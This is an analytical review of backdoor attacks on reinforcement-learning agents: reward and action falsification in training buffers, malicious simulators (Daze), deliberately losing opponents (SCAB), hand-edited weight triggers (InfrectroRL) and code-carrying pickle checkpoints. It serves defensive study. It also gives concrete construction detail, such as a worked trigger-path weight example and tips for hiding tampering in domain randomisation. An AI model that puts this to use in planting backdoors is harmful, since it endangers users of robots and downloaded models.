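*SleeperNets* (2024) describes an approach that needs less advance knowledge. TrojDRL has to choose each reward as the step happens, whereas SleeperNets uses information from completed episodes. According to *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), the attacker looks through the finished episodes and chooses which states and rewards to falsify before the policy update. A rollout buffer holds this kind of data, so its code could set each false reward based on what followed the action, instead of using a fixed +1 or −1. The fixed rewards give the target action a 2-point advantage over the alternatives. If the action reduces later rewards by more than 2 points, the agent has reason to avoid it even when the trigger is present.

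Larger false rewards would solve that problem but are easier to block. According to *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, earlier attacks use rewards far outside the environment's normal range and fail once someone enforces that range. In Breakout, even a reward of −1 is out of range because the player can only gain points. A user who compares the stored rewards with the simulator's would notice the false reward.

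### Retraining with the same library

If the user discards the agent and trains another with the same library, the buffer plants the backdoor again. The new network, whatever its design, starts with random weights and receives another 20,000 falsified samples over 80 million steps.

Vyas and colleagues say that the same applies to fine-tuning, in which a user continues to train an existing agent, but this is less certain. At a poisoning rate of 0.025%, a million steps of fine-tuning produce only 250 falsified samples. The attacker could raise the rate, but Kiourti and colleagues' attack failed when they put all 20,000 of its samples at the end of training. All the TrojanentRL runs that Vyas and colleagues report lasted the full 80 million steps.

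They go further and call TrojanentRL "robust against all DRL backdoor defenses" that involve retraining or fine-tuning. This assumes that the defender runs the defence with the same tampered code. They tested two such defences, SHINE and BIRD, but only against TrojDRL and InfrectroRL, their attack on finished weights. SHINE reconstructs the trigger and retrains the policy to ignore it. BIRD constrains the network's internal activity during fine-tuning.

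Under their assumption, the outcome could depend on the detail they leave unclear. If the buffer rewrites the reward of any sample in which it detects the trigger, it would also falsify the samples from a defence like SHINE, which deliberately trains on triggered frames, and the defence might then strengthen the backdoor. But if the buffer only falsifies samples on its own schedule, one in 4,000, the defence's unaltered samples could easily outnumber the falsified ones.

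The claim also leaves out defences that involve no retraining. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) compares nine defences, five of which work on the finished agent without changing its weights. A tampered buffer does not directly affect these five if they run separately from the training library. *Plan2Cleanse* wrongly describes TrojanentRL as a post-training attack, which could lead a defender to examine the checkpoint while continuing to use the library that produced it.

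### Replacing the library

If the user installs a clean library and trains a new agent from scratch, TrojanentRL cannot return, because the new buffer stores the true samples and none of the old weights remain. Training an Atari agent took about 2.4 hours on Kiourti and colleagues' four-GPU machine. Retraining a large language model or a complex robot could take enough time and computation to tempt a user to keep the old agent.

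Further training with the clean buffer might weaken the old agent's backdoor. When Kiourti and colleagues falsified samples only at the start or in the middle of a run, the finished agent had no working backdoor. Later clean training may have erased the backdoor, or the agent may never have learned it.

There is somewhat better evidence that a defence such as SHINE or BIRD would work once the buffer is clean. In Vyas and colleagues' tests, agents attacked with TrojDRL averaged 20.9 out of 21 points on Pong after SHINE and 20.0 after BIRD. TrojanentRL uses similar falsifications, so agents attacked with it might also recover, but nobody has reported testing this.

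The user also has to check that the replacement is clean. Many projects record the exact version of every package so that others can repeat their results, and pip keeps copies of packages it has downloaded. Either the recorded version or the saved copy could restore the tampered release on the next installation. The malicious code could also have altered other packages in the same installation, so building a new environment is safer than replacing only the one library.

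## Malicious simulators and downloaded opponents

TrojanentRL plants its backdoor by falsifying samples as the training program stores them. An attacker can also tamper with the experience the agent learns from without changing the training program. Daze, by Rathbun and colleagues, does this through a malicious simulator. SCAB, which Liu and colleagues presented at ICML in 2026, does it through a downloaded opponent that the agent trains against. In both attacks, the user's loss function, rollout buffer and reward code can be clean, and every stored reward is one the agent actually earned.

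### What the simulator controls

In Daze, an attacker builds an accurate simulator, hides the attack in it and releases it. With simulators such as MuJoCo and PyBullet, the user's own code computes the rewards, so a malicious simulator cannot reward the agent for taking the target action, as TrojDRL does, and cannot detect which actions bring high rewards. Daze therefore works without reading or changing rewards.

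If the simulator runs in the same Python process as the training script, its code could access the rewards anyway. But Daze only needs to receive actions and return states, so it would also work from a separate program or another company's server.

The simulator still decides what the agent sees and which action it carries out. Daze leaves the simulated physics unchanged but occasionally adds the trigger to an observation. If the agent doesn't respond with the target action, Daze replaces its next few actions with random ones. Random actions work poorly for almost any task. A robot, for example, tends to fall over or miss its goal, so it earns less reward whatever reward code the user has written.

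### Benign, triggered and dazed states

The simulator returns a benign state unmarked, while a triggered state includes the trigger. A dazed state has a different mark, such as noise spread over the picture, which signals to the agent that it has lost control.

Rathbun and colleagues implement the attack as a wrapper that runs each time the agent acts:

1. After a benign state, the simulator carries out the agent's action and returns the next state. It adds the trigger with a probability equal to the poisoning rate.
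2. After a triggered state, if the agent chooses the target action, the simulator does nothing. It returns the same state without the trigger, and the agent chooses again.
3. If the agent chooses anything else, the simulator carries out a random action in its place. It keeps acting at random for a set number of steps and then gives control back.

Step 2, the null transition, makes the target action harmless during training. If the simulator accelerated the robot every time it chose "accelerate", the robot would crash and learn to avoid the action. A deployed robot has no null transition, so it accelerates when it chooses the action.

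In the mathematical version of Daze, an agent that takes the target action moves on as if it had never seen the trigger. To do that directly, the simulator would need the action the agent would have chosen in the clean state, but it cannot query the policy. The null transition also solves this problem, because it shows the agent the clean state and lets the simulator observe which action the agent takes.

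The length of the daze is the agent's error multiplied by a constant $k$, rounded up. Rathbun and colleagues mostly use $k = 8$. In a game, any wrong button has an error of 1 and leads to eight random actions. With continuous actions, the error is the largest difference between the agent's action and the target in any one component. If the target is (−1, −1), the action (−0.5, −0.8) leads to four random steps and (0.5, −0.8) leads to twelve. This lets the agent learn from near misses, which matters when it is unlikely to hit the target by chance.

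The paper is unclear about how large an error the simulator tolerates. The text compares the error directly with a threshold, while the pseudocode first multiplies the error by $k$. With a threshold of 0.2, the value the paper uses to measure success, the simulator would tolerate an error of 0.2 under the text's rule but only 0.025 under the pseudocode's.

### What it costs to ignore the trigger

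Suppose good play earns 1 per step and random play earns 0.2. Each dazed step then costs the agent 0.8, and with a discount factor of 0.99, eight of them cost

$$0.8 \times (1 + 0.99 + \dots + 0.99^7) \approx 0.8 \times 7.73 \approx 6.2$$

The null transition still uses up a step. If that step earns nothing, the agent loses 1 by taking the target action, which is still 5.2 better than being dazed. The calculation also assumes that the agent recovers fully afterwards. If the random actions knock the robot over and end the episode, the agent also loses all its later rewards, which could be worth nearly 100 in this example.

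The penalty scales with the task's rewards. If the user's code gives a reward of 100 per step for good play and 20 for random play, the daze reduces the agent's return by about 620, and the attacker doesn't need to know any of these values. TrojDRL's fixed rewards of +1 and −1 would be negligible at this scale.

Daze is weakest where random actions do little harm. If random play earned 0.95 per step, eight dazed steps would reduce the agent's reward by only about 0.4. That is less than the one step of reward it would lose to the null transition, so the agent would do better to ignore the trigger.

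### The two theorems

Let $M$ be the original task and $M'$ the task as the malicious simulator presents it. Rathbun and colleagues prove that the best policy in $M'$ is also the one the attacker wants.

- Theorem 1: a policy that is optimal in $M'$ takes the target action in every triggered state.
- Theorem 2: a policy that is optimal in $M'$ is also optimal in $M$, in every state without the trigger.

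Theorem 2 follows almost directly from Theorem 1. An agent that always takes the target action when it sees the trigger never enters a dazed state, so it faces only the original task. For continuous actions, the agent counts as taking the target action if the error stays within the threshold.

Both theorems depend on Assumption 1, which says roughly that acting at random is never part of the best way to do the task. The formal version calls a policy reasonable if it satisfies

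$$V_\pi(s) > \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mathcal{U}(A)}\big[Q_\pi(s, a)\big]$$

in every state $s$. The left side is the expected return from following the policy $\pi$. The right side is the expected return from taking one action at random and following $\pi$ after that. Assumption 1 requires that for every policy that fails this test, some reasonable policy does better in every state.

Rathbun and colleagues call this a fairly weak assumption that rules out only a few pathological tasks, but taken literally, it rules out CartPole. When the pole is about to pass its limit whichever way the agent pushes, both pushes earn the same final reward, so no policy can beat chance in that state. The researchers accept that the assumption can fail in some states, such as when two paths to a goal are equally long. They argue that the attack should still work if the agent can later reach states where random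 actions hurt. This is plausible, and their experiments support it, but they don't prove it.

The proofs also cover the mathematical version of the attack, which omits the step lost to the null transition, and they describe an optimal policy. Real training only approximates an optimal policy, so whether an agent learns the backdoor in a reasonable time has to be tested experimentally.

### Inner-loop and outer-loop attacks

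Daze has to act while the episode is running. *SleeperNets* calls this an inner-loop attack, in which the attacker must decide at each step whether and how to interfere without knowing what will happen next. TrojDRL is also an inner-loop attack. In an outer-loop attack, the attacker waits until the episode ends, then looks through the whole record and edits it before the learning algorithm uses it.

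According to *SleeperNets*, the two kinds of attack need the same access, because both assume an intruder on the training machine. The access needed is different for a malicious simulator, which handles each step as it happens but has no reason to receive the stored episodes.

The paper's own attack, also called SleeperNets, uses the finished record to cancel out the consequences of an action. In its full-strength form, it adds the trigger to a stored observation and replaces the reward with

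$$r_t = \pm c - \gamma \hat{V}(s_{t+1})$$

where the sign is plus for the target action and minus for any other, and $\hat{V}(s_{t+1})$ is the return that the agent actually went on to collect. Suppose $c$ is 1, the target action led to a later return of 10, and a better action would have led to 50. The false rewards are −8.9 and −50.5. Once the algorithm adds the discounted later returns, the target action scores 1 and the better action −1, however bad the target action really was. A second correction, to the reward one step earlier, keeps the falsification from distorting the agent's ordinary behaviour.

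Without limits on rewards, SleeperNets reached a 100% success rate in all six of the paper's test environments, including car racing and Bitcoin trading. But many training programs clip rewards to a narrow range, which would remove a value such as −50.5.

Q-Incept, the attack in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, keeps rewards within the normal range by changing the recorded action. The attacker finds steps where the agent made a good move, adds the trigger to the stored observation and replaces the recorded action with the target action. If moving right returned the ball in Breakout, the altered record shows that the agent saw the trigger, moved left and did well. The attacker identifies good moves using a separate network trained on the agent's games.

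When the experimenters kept all rewards within the normal range and used a poisoning rate of 0.3%, SleeperNets' success rate was 56% on Q\*bert, 11% on Pacman and 0% on Frogger. Q-Incept reached 100% on all three. On a computer network defense task, Q-Incept reached 93%, but its success rate was less than 5% when the experimenters left out the false actions.

Both attacks need access to rewards and edit stored episodes. Daze does neither, and because its rewards are genuine, checking their range cannot detect it.

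### Results in simulation

Rathbun and colleagues tested Daze on three MuJoCo tasks, two robot tasks of their own and four Atari games. They trained each agent with PPO and averaged the results over five training runs. The return columns show how the agents performed without the trigger.

| Task | Steps with trigger | Steps dazed | Attack success rate | Return, backdoored agent | Return, clean agent |
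|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 1% | 2.0% | 92.4% | 1,627.8 | 1,736.3 |
| Hopper | 1% | 0.3% | 94.1% | 2,321.5 | 2,085.4 |
| Reacher | 1% | 0.19% | 98.5% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Intersection (robot) | 1% | 2.3% | 92.3% | 226.7 | 238.4 |
| Waiter (robot) | 1% | 1.7% | 93.2% | 392.7 | 441.3 |
| Q\*bert | 0.3% | 0.12% | 99.3% | 18,052 | 17,322 |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 0.23% | 99.9% | 479.8 | 380.4 |
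| Pacman | 0.3% | 0.18% | 99.4% | 591.8 | 628.7 |
| Breakout | 0.3% | 0.19% | 97.6% | 465.6 | 476.5 |

The success rates are high everywhere, and clean performance is mostly close to normal. The largest loss is 11%, in Waiter. Small differences in return mean little, however. When the experimenters retrained Hopper agents with the same attack settings for another comparison, the average return was 1,926.3 instead of 2,321.5.

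In the MuJoCo tasks, the target action was −1 for every joint, which makes the simulated robot fall over or stop. The trigger was the same artificial flag that marked the dazed states, appended to the observation. No sensor on a real robot would supply that number, and a user might notice that the observation was longer than the manual specifies. The results therefore show that agents learn the response, but not that anyone could trigger it after deployment. The paper's stated aim here was to compare the attacks, not to design a trigger.

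On these three tasks, TrojDRL's success rate was at most 66% and SleeperNets' was at most 8%. Both were designed for tasks where the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions, so Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt them to continuous actions. They acknowledge that better adaptations may be possible. They left Q-Incept out of the comparison because it is harder to adapt.

The Atari comparison is less favourable to Daze than the paper suggests. The paper describes Daze's clean performance as much better than that of all earlier attacks, but TrojDRL and SleeperNets both scored higher on Breakout. It also says every attack used a poisoning rate of 0.3%, but its returns for Q-Incept are identical to those that *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* reports for rates of 0.1% and, on Breakout, 0.05%. At 0.3%, Q-Incept's return on Pacman was 583.0, not 457.1, which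 is only slightly below Daze's, and its return on Q\*bert was higher than Daze's. Daze's results are still impressive because it comes close to these attacks without access to rewards.

Lengthening the daze helped the attack more than showing the trigger more often. On Hopper, with the trigger in 1% of steps, the success rate rose from 40% at $k = 1$ to 70% at 4, 92% at 8 and 96% at 16. Showing the trigger in 2% of steps gave the lowest success rate at every $k$, and at $k = 16$ it also cut the agent's return when the trigger was absent by about a third. An attacker has little reason to show the trigger that often, since showing it in 0.25% of steps with $k = 16$ gave a success rate of 95%.

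Daze also worked with two other training algorithms. With TD3, which trains a network to predict the value of each action, it reached at least 99.5% on the three MuJoCo tasks. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that such a network learns directly that dazed states are bad, and therefore that actions leading to them are too. (Their TD3 and PPO tables give the same clean Hopper return and standard deviation, so the TD3 entry is probably a copying error and not evidence of TD3's clean performance.) With DQN, an older algorithm for games, Daze reached 97% on Q\*bert but only 74% on Breakout, or 90% when the poisoning rate was increased to 1%.

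### Results on real robots

The two robot tasks used a more realistic trigger, a plus-shaped object in front of the camera. In Intersection, the wheeled robot at the crossroads has to let another robot cross first. In Waiter, a larger robot carries a ball on a plate to a table three metres away. Both agents see only the last eight images from a depth camera, which records distances. During training, the simulator varied the position and size of the plus so that the agents would recognise it under different conditions.

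The experimenters then loaded the trained policies onto real robots, cut a plus out of foam and hung it from the ceiling. At the intersection, the robot began to stop, then detected the plus and drove on into the other robot. The waiter robot turned sharply left, hit a wall and dropped the ball. The intersection robot and the waiter robot both did their jobs when the plus was absent.

As far as Rathbun and colleagues know, theirs is the first RL backdoor to work on real robots. But the success rates in the table come from simulation. For the real robots, the paper provides only videos and graphs of their speed from a couple of runs, which aren't enough to show how often the trigger works outside the simulator.

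The test was also easier than a real attack would be. The experimenters gave the simulated rooms the same size and bare walls as the real ones, and they knew the robot, camera, task and trigger in advance. A malicious developer of a general-purpose physics simulator would have to choose a trigger and a target action that made sense for many different robots.

### Hiding the changes among legitimate ones

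A user who watched the simulator closely might notice strange marks in some pictures and robots that ignore their commands. Rathbun and colleagues argue that an attacker could hide both in domain randomisation. To prepare agents for the differences between simulation and reality, developers vary the lighting, add noise to the sensors and sometimes carry out a different action from the one the agent chose. The paper shows a triggered picture and a dazed one beside a simulated sensor fault that blanks part of the picture, as happened with the experimenters' own depth camera. All three could pass for realistic disturbances.

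The number of samples would also help the attacker, because robotics developers often run hundreds or thousands of simulations at once, far more than anyone can watch.

The paper doesn't test whether this disguise would fool anyone. Daze's random actions always follow a trigger that the agent failed to obey, whereas ordinary randomisation is unrelated to what the agent does. Its null transitions also leave pairs of steps where the agent acted and nothing moved. An investigator who knew what to look for could search the logs for these patterns, or replay the actions in a trusted simulator. A user who switched randomisation off and still saw random actions would have reason to be suspicious.

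For now, Rathbun and colleagues advise using open-source or in-house simulators, whose code users can inspect, though they admit that inspection can miss things. Reading the public source also won't reveal tampering during packaging. The researchers did not test any defence against Daze. Two existing defences, BIRD and state sanitisation, need clean training data to learn what normal observations look like, and a user whose only simulator is malicious has no such data.

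### An opponent that loses on purpose

Daze punishes the agent for ignoring the trigger, while SCAB (Supply-Chain Backdoor) rewards it for obeying, through a downloaded opponent that makes only legal moves but can be made to lose.

Both the trigger and the desired response are sequences of moves. In most of Liu and colleagues' experiments, the opponent stands still for four steps as the trigger, and the attacker wants the agent to stand still for the next four. The opponent switches between four states:

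1. In the Winning state, it plays normally. At each step there is a small chance, 3% in the main experiments, that it will start the trigger.
2. In the Triggering state, it makes the trigger moves.
3. In the Observing state, it plays normally again and checks whether the agent responds as desired. If the agent makes a wrong move, the opponent returns to Winning.
4. In the Rewarding state, which follows a complete response, it loses on purpose until its losses pass a set limit. Then it returns to Winning.

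The opponent uses a second policy to lose quickly. The attacker trains this policy in advance against rivals that try not to win, so that it learns to lose to almost anyone. In Pong the opponent avoids the ball, in Boxing it moves its head into the other player's fist, and in Surround, where players try not to hit walls, it steers into the nearest one.

The opponent also needs the agent's last move, which the game doesn't provide. It uses a detector, a small neural network that infers the move from recent frames. For example, if the agent's paddle has moved up, the detector outputs "up". Liu and colleagues trained the detector on 100,000 examples per game from players that moved at random, and it was correct more than 99.5% of the time.

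The agent's learning algorithm reinforces standing still after the opponent pauses, because easy points follow. Any later opponent who knows this trigger can pause to make the agent freeze for four steps, and play to win instead of conceding points.

### How well SCAB works

The paper's main claims are a peak success rate above 90% and a fall in returns of more than 80%, with 3% of the training data corrupted. The results for agents trained with PPO depend heavily on the game and the type of network. An LSTM is a network with a memory of earlier steps, while the CNN here sees only the last ten frames. The last three columns give the agent's return when the opponent spends none, 10% or 30% of its steps on trigger moves.

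| Game | Network | Attack success rate | Return, no trigger | Return, 10% | Return, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | CNN | 34.4% | 15.3 | 12.5 | 9.4 |
| Pong | LSTM | 48.0% | 14.1 | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| Boxing | CNN | 35.0% | 87.6 | 69.4 | 57.1 |
| Boxing | LSTM | 91.3% | 82.6 | 67.9 | 13.1 |
| Surround | CNN | 67.3% | 8.9 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Surround | LSTM | 83.2% | 9.0 | 4.5 | 0.7 |

The success rate passes 90% only in Boxing with an LSTM, and returns fall by more than 80% only when the opponent uses the trigger in nearly a third of its steps. Even the lower success rates are far above chance. In normal play on Surround, the agent made the four-step response only 0.7% of the time. The opponent's pauses don't explain the lower returns, since a clean Pong agent facing the same pauses scored slightly better than usual.

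Liu and colleagues think agents with a memory are more vulnerable because the reward comes some time after the response. The opponent can also reward the agent more easily in games where the players affect each other more.

The 3% figure probably understates the interference, because in the pseudocode it is the chance of starting a trigger at each normal step. The opponent would then make four trigger moves for about every 33 normal ones, plus the steps in which it loses on purpose.

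The attack is also easier to notice than the paper claims. On Pong with a CNN, the backdoored agent scored 15.3 against a normal opponent, compared with 18.9 for a clean agent. When the opponent started triggers only 1% of the time, the agent scored 18.8 and the attack's success rate was almost the same, at 33.4%. The paper reports no noticeable differences in training statistics for Pong with an LSTM at the 3% setting or for any of the three games at 1%. But in its 1% figures for Surround, the average game lasted 1,837 steps with the attack and 1,241 without it.

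Liu and colleagues tried to make the attack more efficient by training another network to choose when the opponent should start the trigger. The attack's success rate generally rose above 80% during training, but fell to between 12% and 26% in tests on Pong. The network had learned to pick moments when standing still did the agent no harm, so the agent never learned to stand still when doing so would harm it.

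SCAB also works in team games, where a malicious partner plays badly whenever the agent fails to respond. In a four-player volleyball game, the success rate was 42%. In Simple Push, a game with continuous actions, it was 78%, but the agent's average return without the trigger fell from −24.4 to −42.7.

### Code, weights and defences

As tested, SCAB cannot be distributed as a single ordinary network, because program code adds up the opponent's losses and switches between the four states. A user who accepts only a file of weights and loads it into a standard network would therefore not run the attack. Liu and colleagues leave removing this logic, or hiding it in the network's design, to future work. A network with memory might learn to imitate the whole program, since it can keep track of earlier steps, but the paper includes no test of this.

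The only defence the paper tests is fine-tuning, in which the backdoored agent continues to train against normal players. On Surround with an LSTM, 128,000 further steps reduced the attack's success rate from 83.2% to 69.5%, mostly in the first 102,400. When the opponent used the trigger in 30% of its steps, the agent's return still fell from 9.4 to 3.1. The paper mentions anomaly detection, policy smoothing (which adds random noise to the agent's observations) and certified defences as other possibilities.

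A user could also train against several opponents from different sources, so that a malicious one supplies only part of the experience. Liu and colleagues say that agents remain vulnerable after such training, but they cite the fine-tuning test and the four-player game as evidence. Neither rotates opponents throughout training in a two-player game. Users can avoid downloading opponents by training their own, for example by having copies of the agent play each other.

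## Tampered policies in packaged checkpoints

InfrectroRL, the other attack by Vyas and colleagues, starts after a clean training run has finished, whereas TrojanentRL, Daze and SCAB act while the agent is learning. The attacker downloads the saved policy, changes some of its weights and publishes the result, for instance on Hugging Face under a name similar to the original's. Because the training code, samples and rewards were genuine, an investigator with a complete log of the training run would find nothing wrong with it.

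The method comes from image classification. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Data Free Backdoor Attacks*, planted backdoors in finished classifiers without data, further training or changes to the network's design. Needing no data helps an attacker because publishers often release a model but keep its training data private. Cao and colleagues report that the attack always succeeded when the trigger was present and reduced accuracy by less than 3% when it was absent. Vyas and colleagues adapted the method to policies trained with PPO. They chose PPO because public repositories hold so many policies trained with it. They say the attack takes minutes on a graphics processor, compared with hours or days for attacks that have to train the agent.

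### A path that only the trigger activates

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, adds a constant called the bias and passes the total through an activation function. In the networks that InfrectroRL attacks, this function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The attacker picks one neuron in every layer before the output and turns these neurons into a path:

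1. In the first layer, the attacker picks a neuron at random to be the switch and sets its weights to zero for every pixel outside the trigger. The rest of the picture can then no longer affect it.
2. The attacker chooses the trigger values that excite the switch most. A pixel with a positive weight gets the highest value allowed, and any other trigger pixel gets the lowest.
3. The attacker adjusts the switch's weights and bias so that the exact trigger produces a small positive output, and a picture that differs noticeably from it produces zero.
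4. In each later layer, the attacker picks a neuron that receives the previous one's output and makes it pass on a stronger signal.
5. In the output layer, the attacker sets the weights so that the signal raises the target action's score and lowers all the others.

Take a trigger of three white pixels, each with the value 1. The switch gives each of them a weight of 5 and has a bias of −14.5:

$$q_1 = \max(0,\; 5s_1 + 5s_2 + 5s_3 - 14.5)$$

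With the trigger present, the sum is 15 − 14.5 = 0.5, and the switch outputs 0.5. If all three pixels are at 0.9, the sum is 13.5 − 14.5 = −1, and the switch outputs 0. The switch turns off once the pixels fall short of pure white by a total of 0.1.

An output of 0.5 is too weak to change the agent's decision. Suppose the network gives the target action a score of 1 on some frame and the highest-scoring action a score of 4. If the attacker fed the 0.5 straight into the output layer, adding it to the first score and subtracting it from the second, the scores would be 1.5 and 3.5, and the agent would probably still choose the second action. The path therefore amplifies the signal first, in this example by 10 in each of two further layers.

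| Stage | Trigger pixels at 1 | Trigger pixels at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second layer | 5 | 0 |
| Third layer | 50 | 0 |
| Target action's score | 1 + 50 = 51 | 1 |
| Preferred action's score | 4 − 50 = −46 | 4 |

The agent takes the target action almost every time the trigger is present. Otherwise, the path carries zeros and doesn't change the scores.

The attack somewhat impairs the agent's normal play, because the original policy used the neurons on the path for other computations. On clean frames, the altered policy plays like the original with those neurons removed. Removing one neuron from a wide layer has little effect. In the convolutional networks that usually process images, however, the attacker has to take over a whole filter, which scans the entire image, and a layer may have only a few dozen filters.

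The attacker also has to decide how strict the switch should be. A bias of −13 instead of −14.5 would make it output 2 for the exact trigger and 0.5 for pixels at 0.9. That would suit an attacker who has to show the trigger to a real camera, which rarely records the same brightness twice. But a less strict switch is more likely to respond to something in normal play. Vyas and colleagues tested InfrectroRL only on Atari games, where the experimenter can set each pixel exactly.

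### Results on the Atari games

Each attacked policy had been trained for 10 million steps with settings from a public collection of Stable-Baselines3 agents. Vyas and colleagues used the same six games and 150 test episodes as for TrojanentRL.

| Game | Attack success rate | Clean data accuracy | Drop in return with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 99.25% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Breakout | 99.86% | 100.00% | 98.67% |
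| Q\*bert | 100.00% | 85.21% | 100.00% |
| Space Invaders | 100.00% | 100.00% | 73.41% |
| Seaquest | 100.00% | 87.25% | 97.64% |
| Beam Rider | 100.00% | 94.36% | 75.63% |

InfrectroRL's success rate never falls below 99.25%, whereas TrojanentRL's was only 23% to 31% on Breakout, Q\*bert and Space Invaders. The difference makes sense because TrojanentRL depends on the agent learning a response from about 20,000 falsified samples among 80 million, while InfrectroRL writes the response directly into the weights.

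Clean performance varies more between games. The altered agents lost nothing in three games, but the Q\*bert agent lost about 15% of its score and the Seaquest agent about 13%. Vyas and colleagues say that InfrectroRL preserves clean performance better than TrojDRL and BadRL in almost all the games. In their table it beats TrojDRL on all six games and BadRL on four, though the doubts about where the TrojDRL figures came from apply here too. A 15% loss might alert somebody who knows the original agent's score, but anyone who finds only the altered copy has nothing to compare it with, and the attacker can publish the lower score as normal.

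In Space Invaders and Beam Rider, the agent always took the target action and still kept about a quarter of its return. Both are shooting games, where an agent that repeats one action may keep scoring for a while. In further tests on four games, the choice of target action had little effect on the return. Vyas and colleagues assume that repeating any single action moves the agent into a corner or keeps it in one place. If so, most of the damage comes from keeping the trigger on the screen, and an attacker who could show it for only a frame or two would do much less harm.

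Among the other settings tested, a larger amplification factor lowered the agent's return, as the toy example would suggest. Neither the switch's output on the trigger nor the trigger's size, from 1 to 12 pixels, made a difference. These tests measure how well the attack works, but not how much it harms the agent's performance in normal play. A one-pixel trigger is far more likely than a twelve-pixel one to appear by accident, and the tests do not show how often that happens.

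### What the theorem guarantees

Vyas and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that the attack does little harm to clean performance. It has two parts. A lemma states that, on clean inputs, the backdoored policy earns the same expected return as a pruned policy, meaning the original without the neurons on the path. This holds as long as no clean frame activates the switch. Their Theorem 2 then limits how far the pruned policy $\pi_p$ can differ from the original policy $\pi$:

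$$|J(\pi) - J(\pi_p)| \le 2\,r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{B_j}{\sigma\,(1-\gamma)}\right]$$

Here $J$ is the expected discounted return, $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The amount of randomness the policy adds to its actions is $\sigma$, and $B_j$ is the total strength of the connections from input $j$ through the hidden layer to the output. The limit on how much the two policies differ, on average, in the probabilities of the next state is $\delta$. If $\delta$ is 0.01, those probabilities differ on average by at most one percentage point.

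Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and rewards lie between −1 and 1. The best conceivable agent earns 1 at every step, for a return of 100, and the worst earns −100. No two policies can therefore differ by more than 200. With these values, the theorem's limit is

$$19{,}800\,\delta + 200\,\frac{B_j}{\sigma}$$

If $\delta$ is 0.001 and $B_j$ is a tenth of $\sigma$, the limit is 19.8 + 20, or about 40, which would be a useful but loose guarantee. But the first term alone exceeds 200 once $\delta$ exceeds 200 / 19,800, or about 0.01, and the second does once $B_j$ exceeds $\sigma$. In either case, the theorem guarantees only what is true of any two policies.

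A $\delta$ of 0.01 is small. Both policies run in the same environment, so $\delta$ can only come from differences in how they act, and the theorem assumes its value. In effect, the user must already know that the two policies behave almost identically at each step. Vyas and colleagues report no values of $\delta$, $B_j$ or $\sigma$ for the agents they attacked.

The theorem also doesn't cover those agents. It assumes a network with one fully connected hidden layer and a Gaussian policy, which draws a continuous action, such as the force applied at a joint, from a bell curve centered on the network's output. Atari agents choose from a list of buttons, and their networks normally have several layers, some of them convolutional. Vyas and colleagues argue that the proof extends easily to more layers and can be adapted to other kinds of policy, but they leave convolutions to future research.

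The proof also covers a different change from the one the attack makes. It disconnects one input from every neuron in the hidden layer, as if the agent could no longer see one pixel, whereas the attack takes over one neuron and leaves the others connected to all the pixels. A limit on the damage from losing a neuron would have to depend on how much that neuron contributed to the output, which $B_j$ does not measure. The theorem therefore does not show that InfrectroRL is hard to notice. The evidence for that is the table of results, which is weaker on Q\*bert and Seaquest.

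### Checkpoints that run code when they load

InfrectroRL needs only the numbers in a checkpoint, but many checkpoint files can also contain code. Python's standard format for saving objects is pickle, which libraries such as PyTorch have long used for models. A pickle file holds instructions that Python carries out to rebuild the object, and these can include calls to any function the attacker chooses. Loading the file runs the instructions, before the user has done anything with the model.

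According to the security training company 8kSec, the firm ReversingLabs found models on Hugging Face in early 2025 whose creators had compressed a malicious pickle in an unusual way to get it past the site's scanners. The models carried ordinary malware unrelated to RL.

Code in a pickle file can also tamper with the model stored there. Milanov, of the security company Trail of Bits, demonstrated this with a technique called Sleepy Pickle (The Hacker News, 2024). The attacker adds a short program to a pickle file that contains an unaltered model. When the victim loads the file, the program changes some of the model's weights in memory or replaces the functions that handle its inputs and outputs. In one demonstration, the tampering caused the language model GPT-2-XL to output the claim that drinking bleach cures the flu. The added program made the file less than 0.1% larger. It also checked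 the computer's time zone first, so that the attack could be limited to a chosen region.

Another of Milanov's examples works much like a backdoor. The program records private data that users give the model, and the model returns all of it when a secret word appears in its input. The code that does this is in the program around the model, not in the model's weights.

Sleepy Pickle would suit an attacker who wants to hide an altered policy. The file still contains the original weights, and the altered ones exist only in memory after loading, so a user who extracts the file's weights and compares them with a clean copy will find no difference. Milanov points out that any pickle file the victim loads, not just the policy file, can corrupt a model in the same process. For an RL user, that might include a file of saved observations. Nobody appears to have combined Sleepy Pickle with an attack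 such as InfrectroRL, but the malicious program would only need to write the switch's few numbers into the right places.

A 2026 advisory shows the same weakness in a robotics tool. LeRobot is Hugging Face's open-source platform for robot learning, with nearly 24,000 stars on GitHub (The Hacker News, 2026). It can run a policy on a server, which receives observations from the robot and sends back actions. NVD's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, explains that both sides passed incoming messages to Python's pickle loader without checking who had sent them. Anyone who could reach the server or the robot over the network could therefore run code on it. The flaw affects versions up to 0.5.1 and has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

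The malicious pickle arrives as a network message rather than in a checkpoint, so verifying the checkpoint would not protect the user. An attacker who runs code on the policy server can change the policy in memory, as Sleepy Pickle does, or could bypass the policy and send the robot harmful actions directly.

### What the loading software now refuses

PyTorch's loading function, `torch.load`, has a setting called `weights_only` that restricts it to arrays of numbers and a few other simple types. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change*, a notice to developers, announced that the setting would be on by default. Files that contain only weights load as before, but a file that contains a whole network object fails to load, and other types need the user's explicit permission. Users can still turn the setting off, and the notice tells them to do so if they want to load a whole network object. Someone whose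 newly downloaded policy won't open may well follow that advice without asking why the file needs it.

Stable-Baselines3 took longer to adopt the safe option. According to its *Changelog*, version 2.3.0 turned on `weights_only` for the weights in March 2024, but version 2.3.2 turned it off four weeks later because it caused problems with old versions of PyTorch. The setting returned only in version 2.8.0, in April 2026. In between, the library explicitly passed `weights_only=False` to PyTorch, so PyTorch's safer default did not protect its users.

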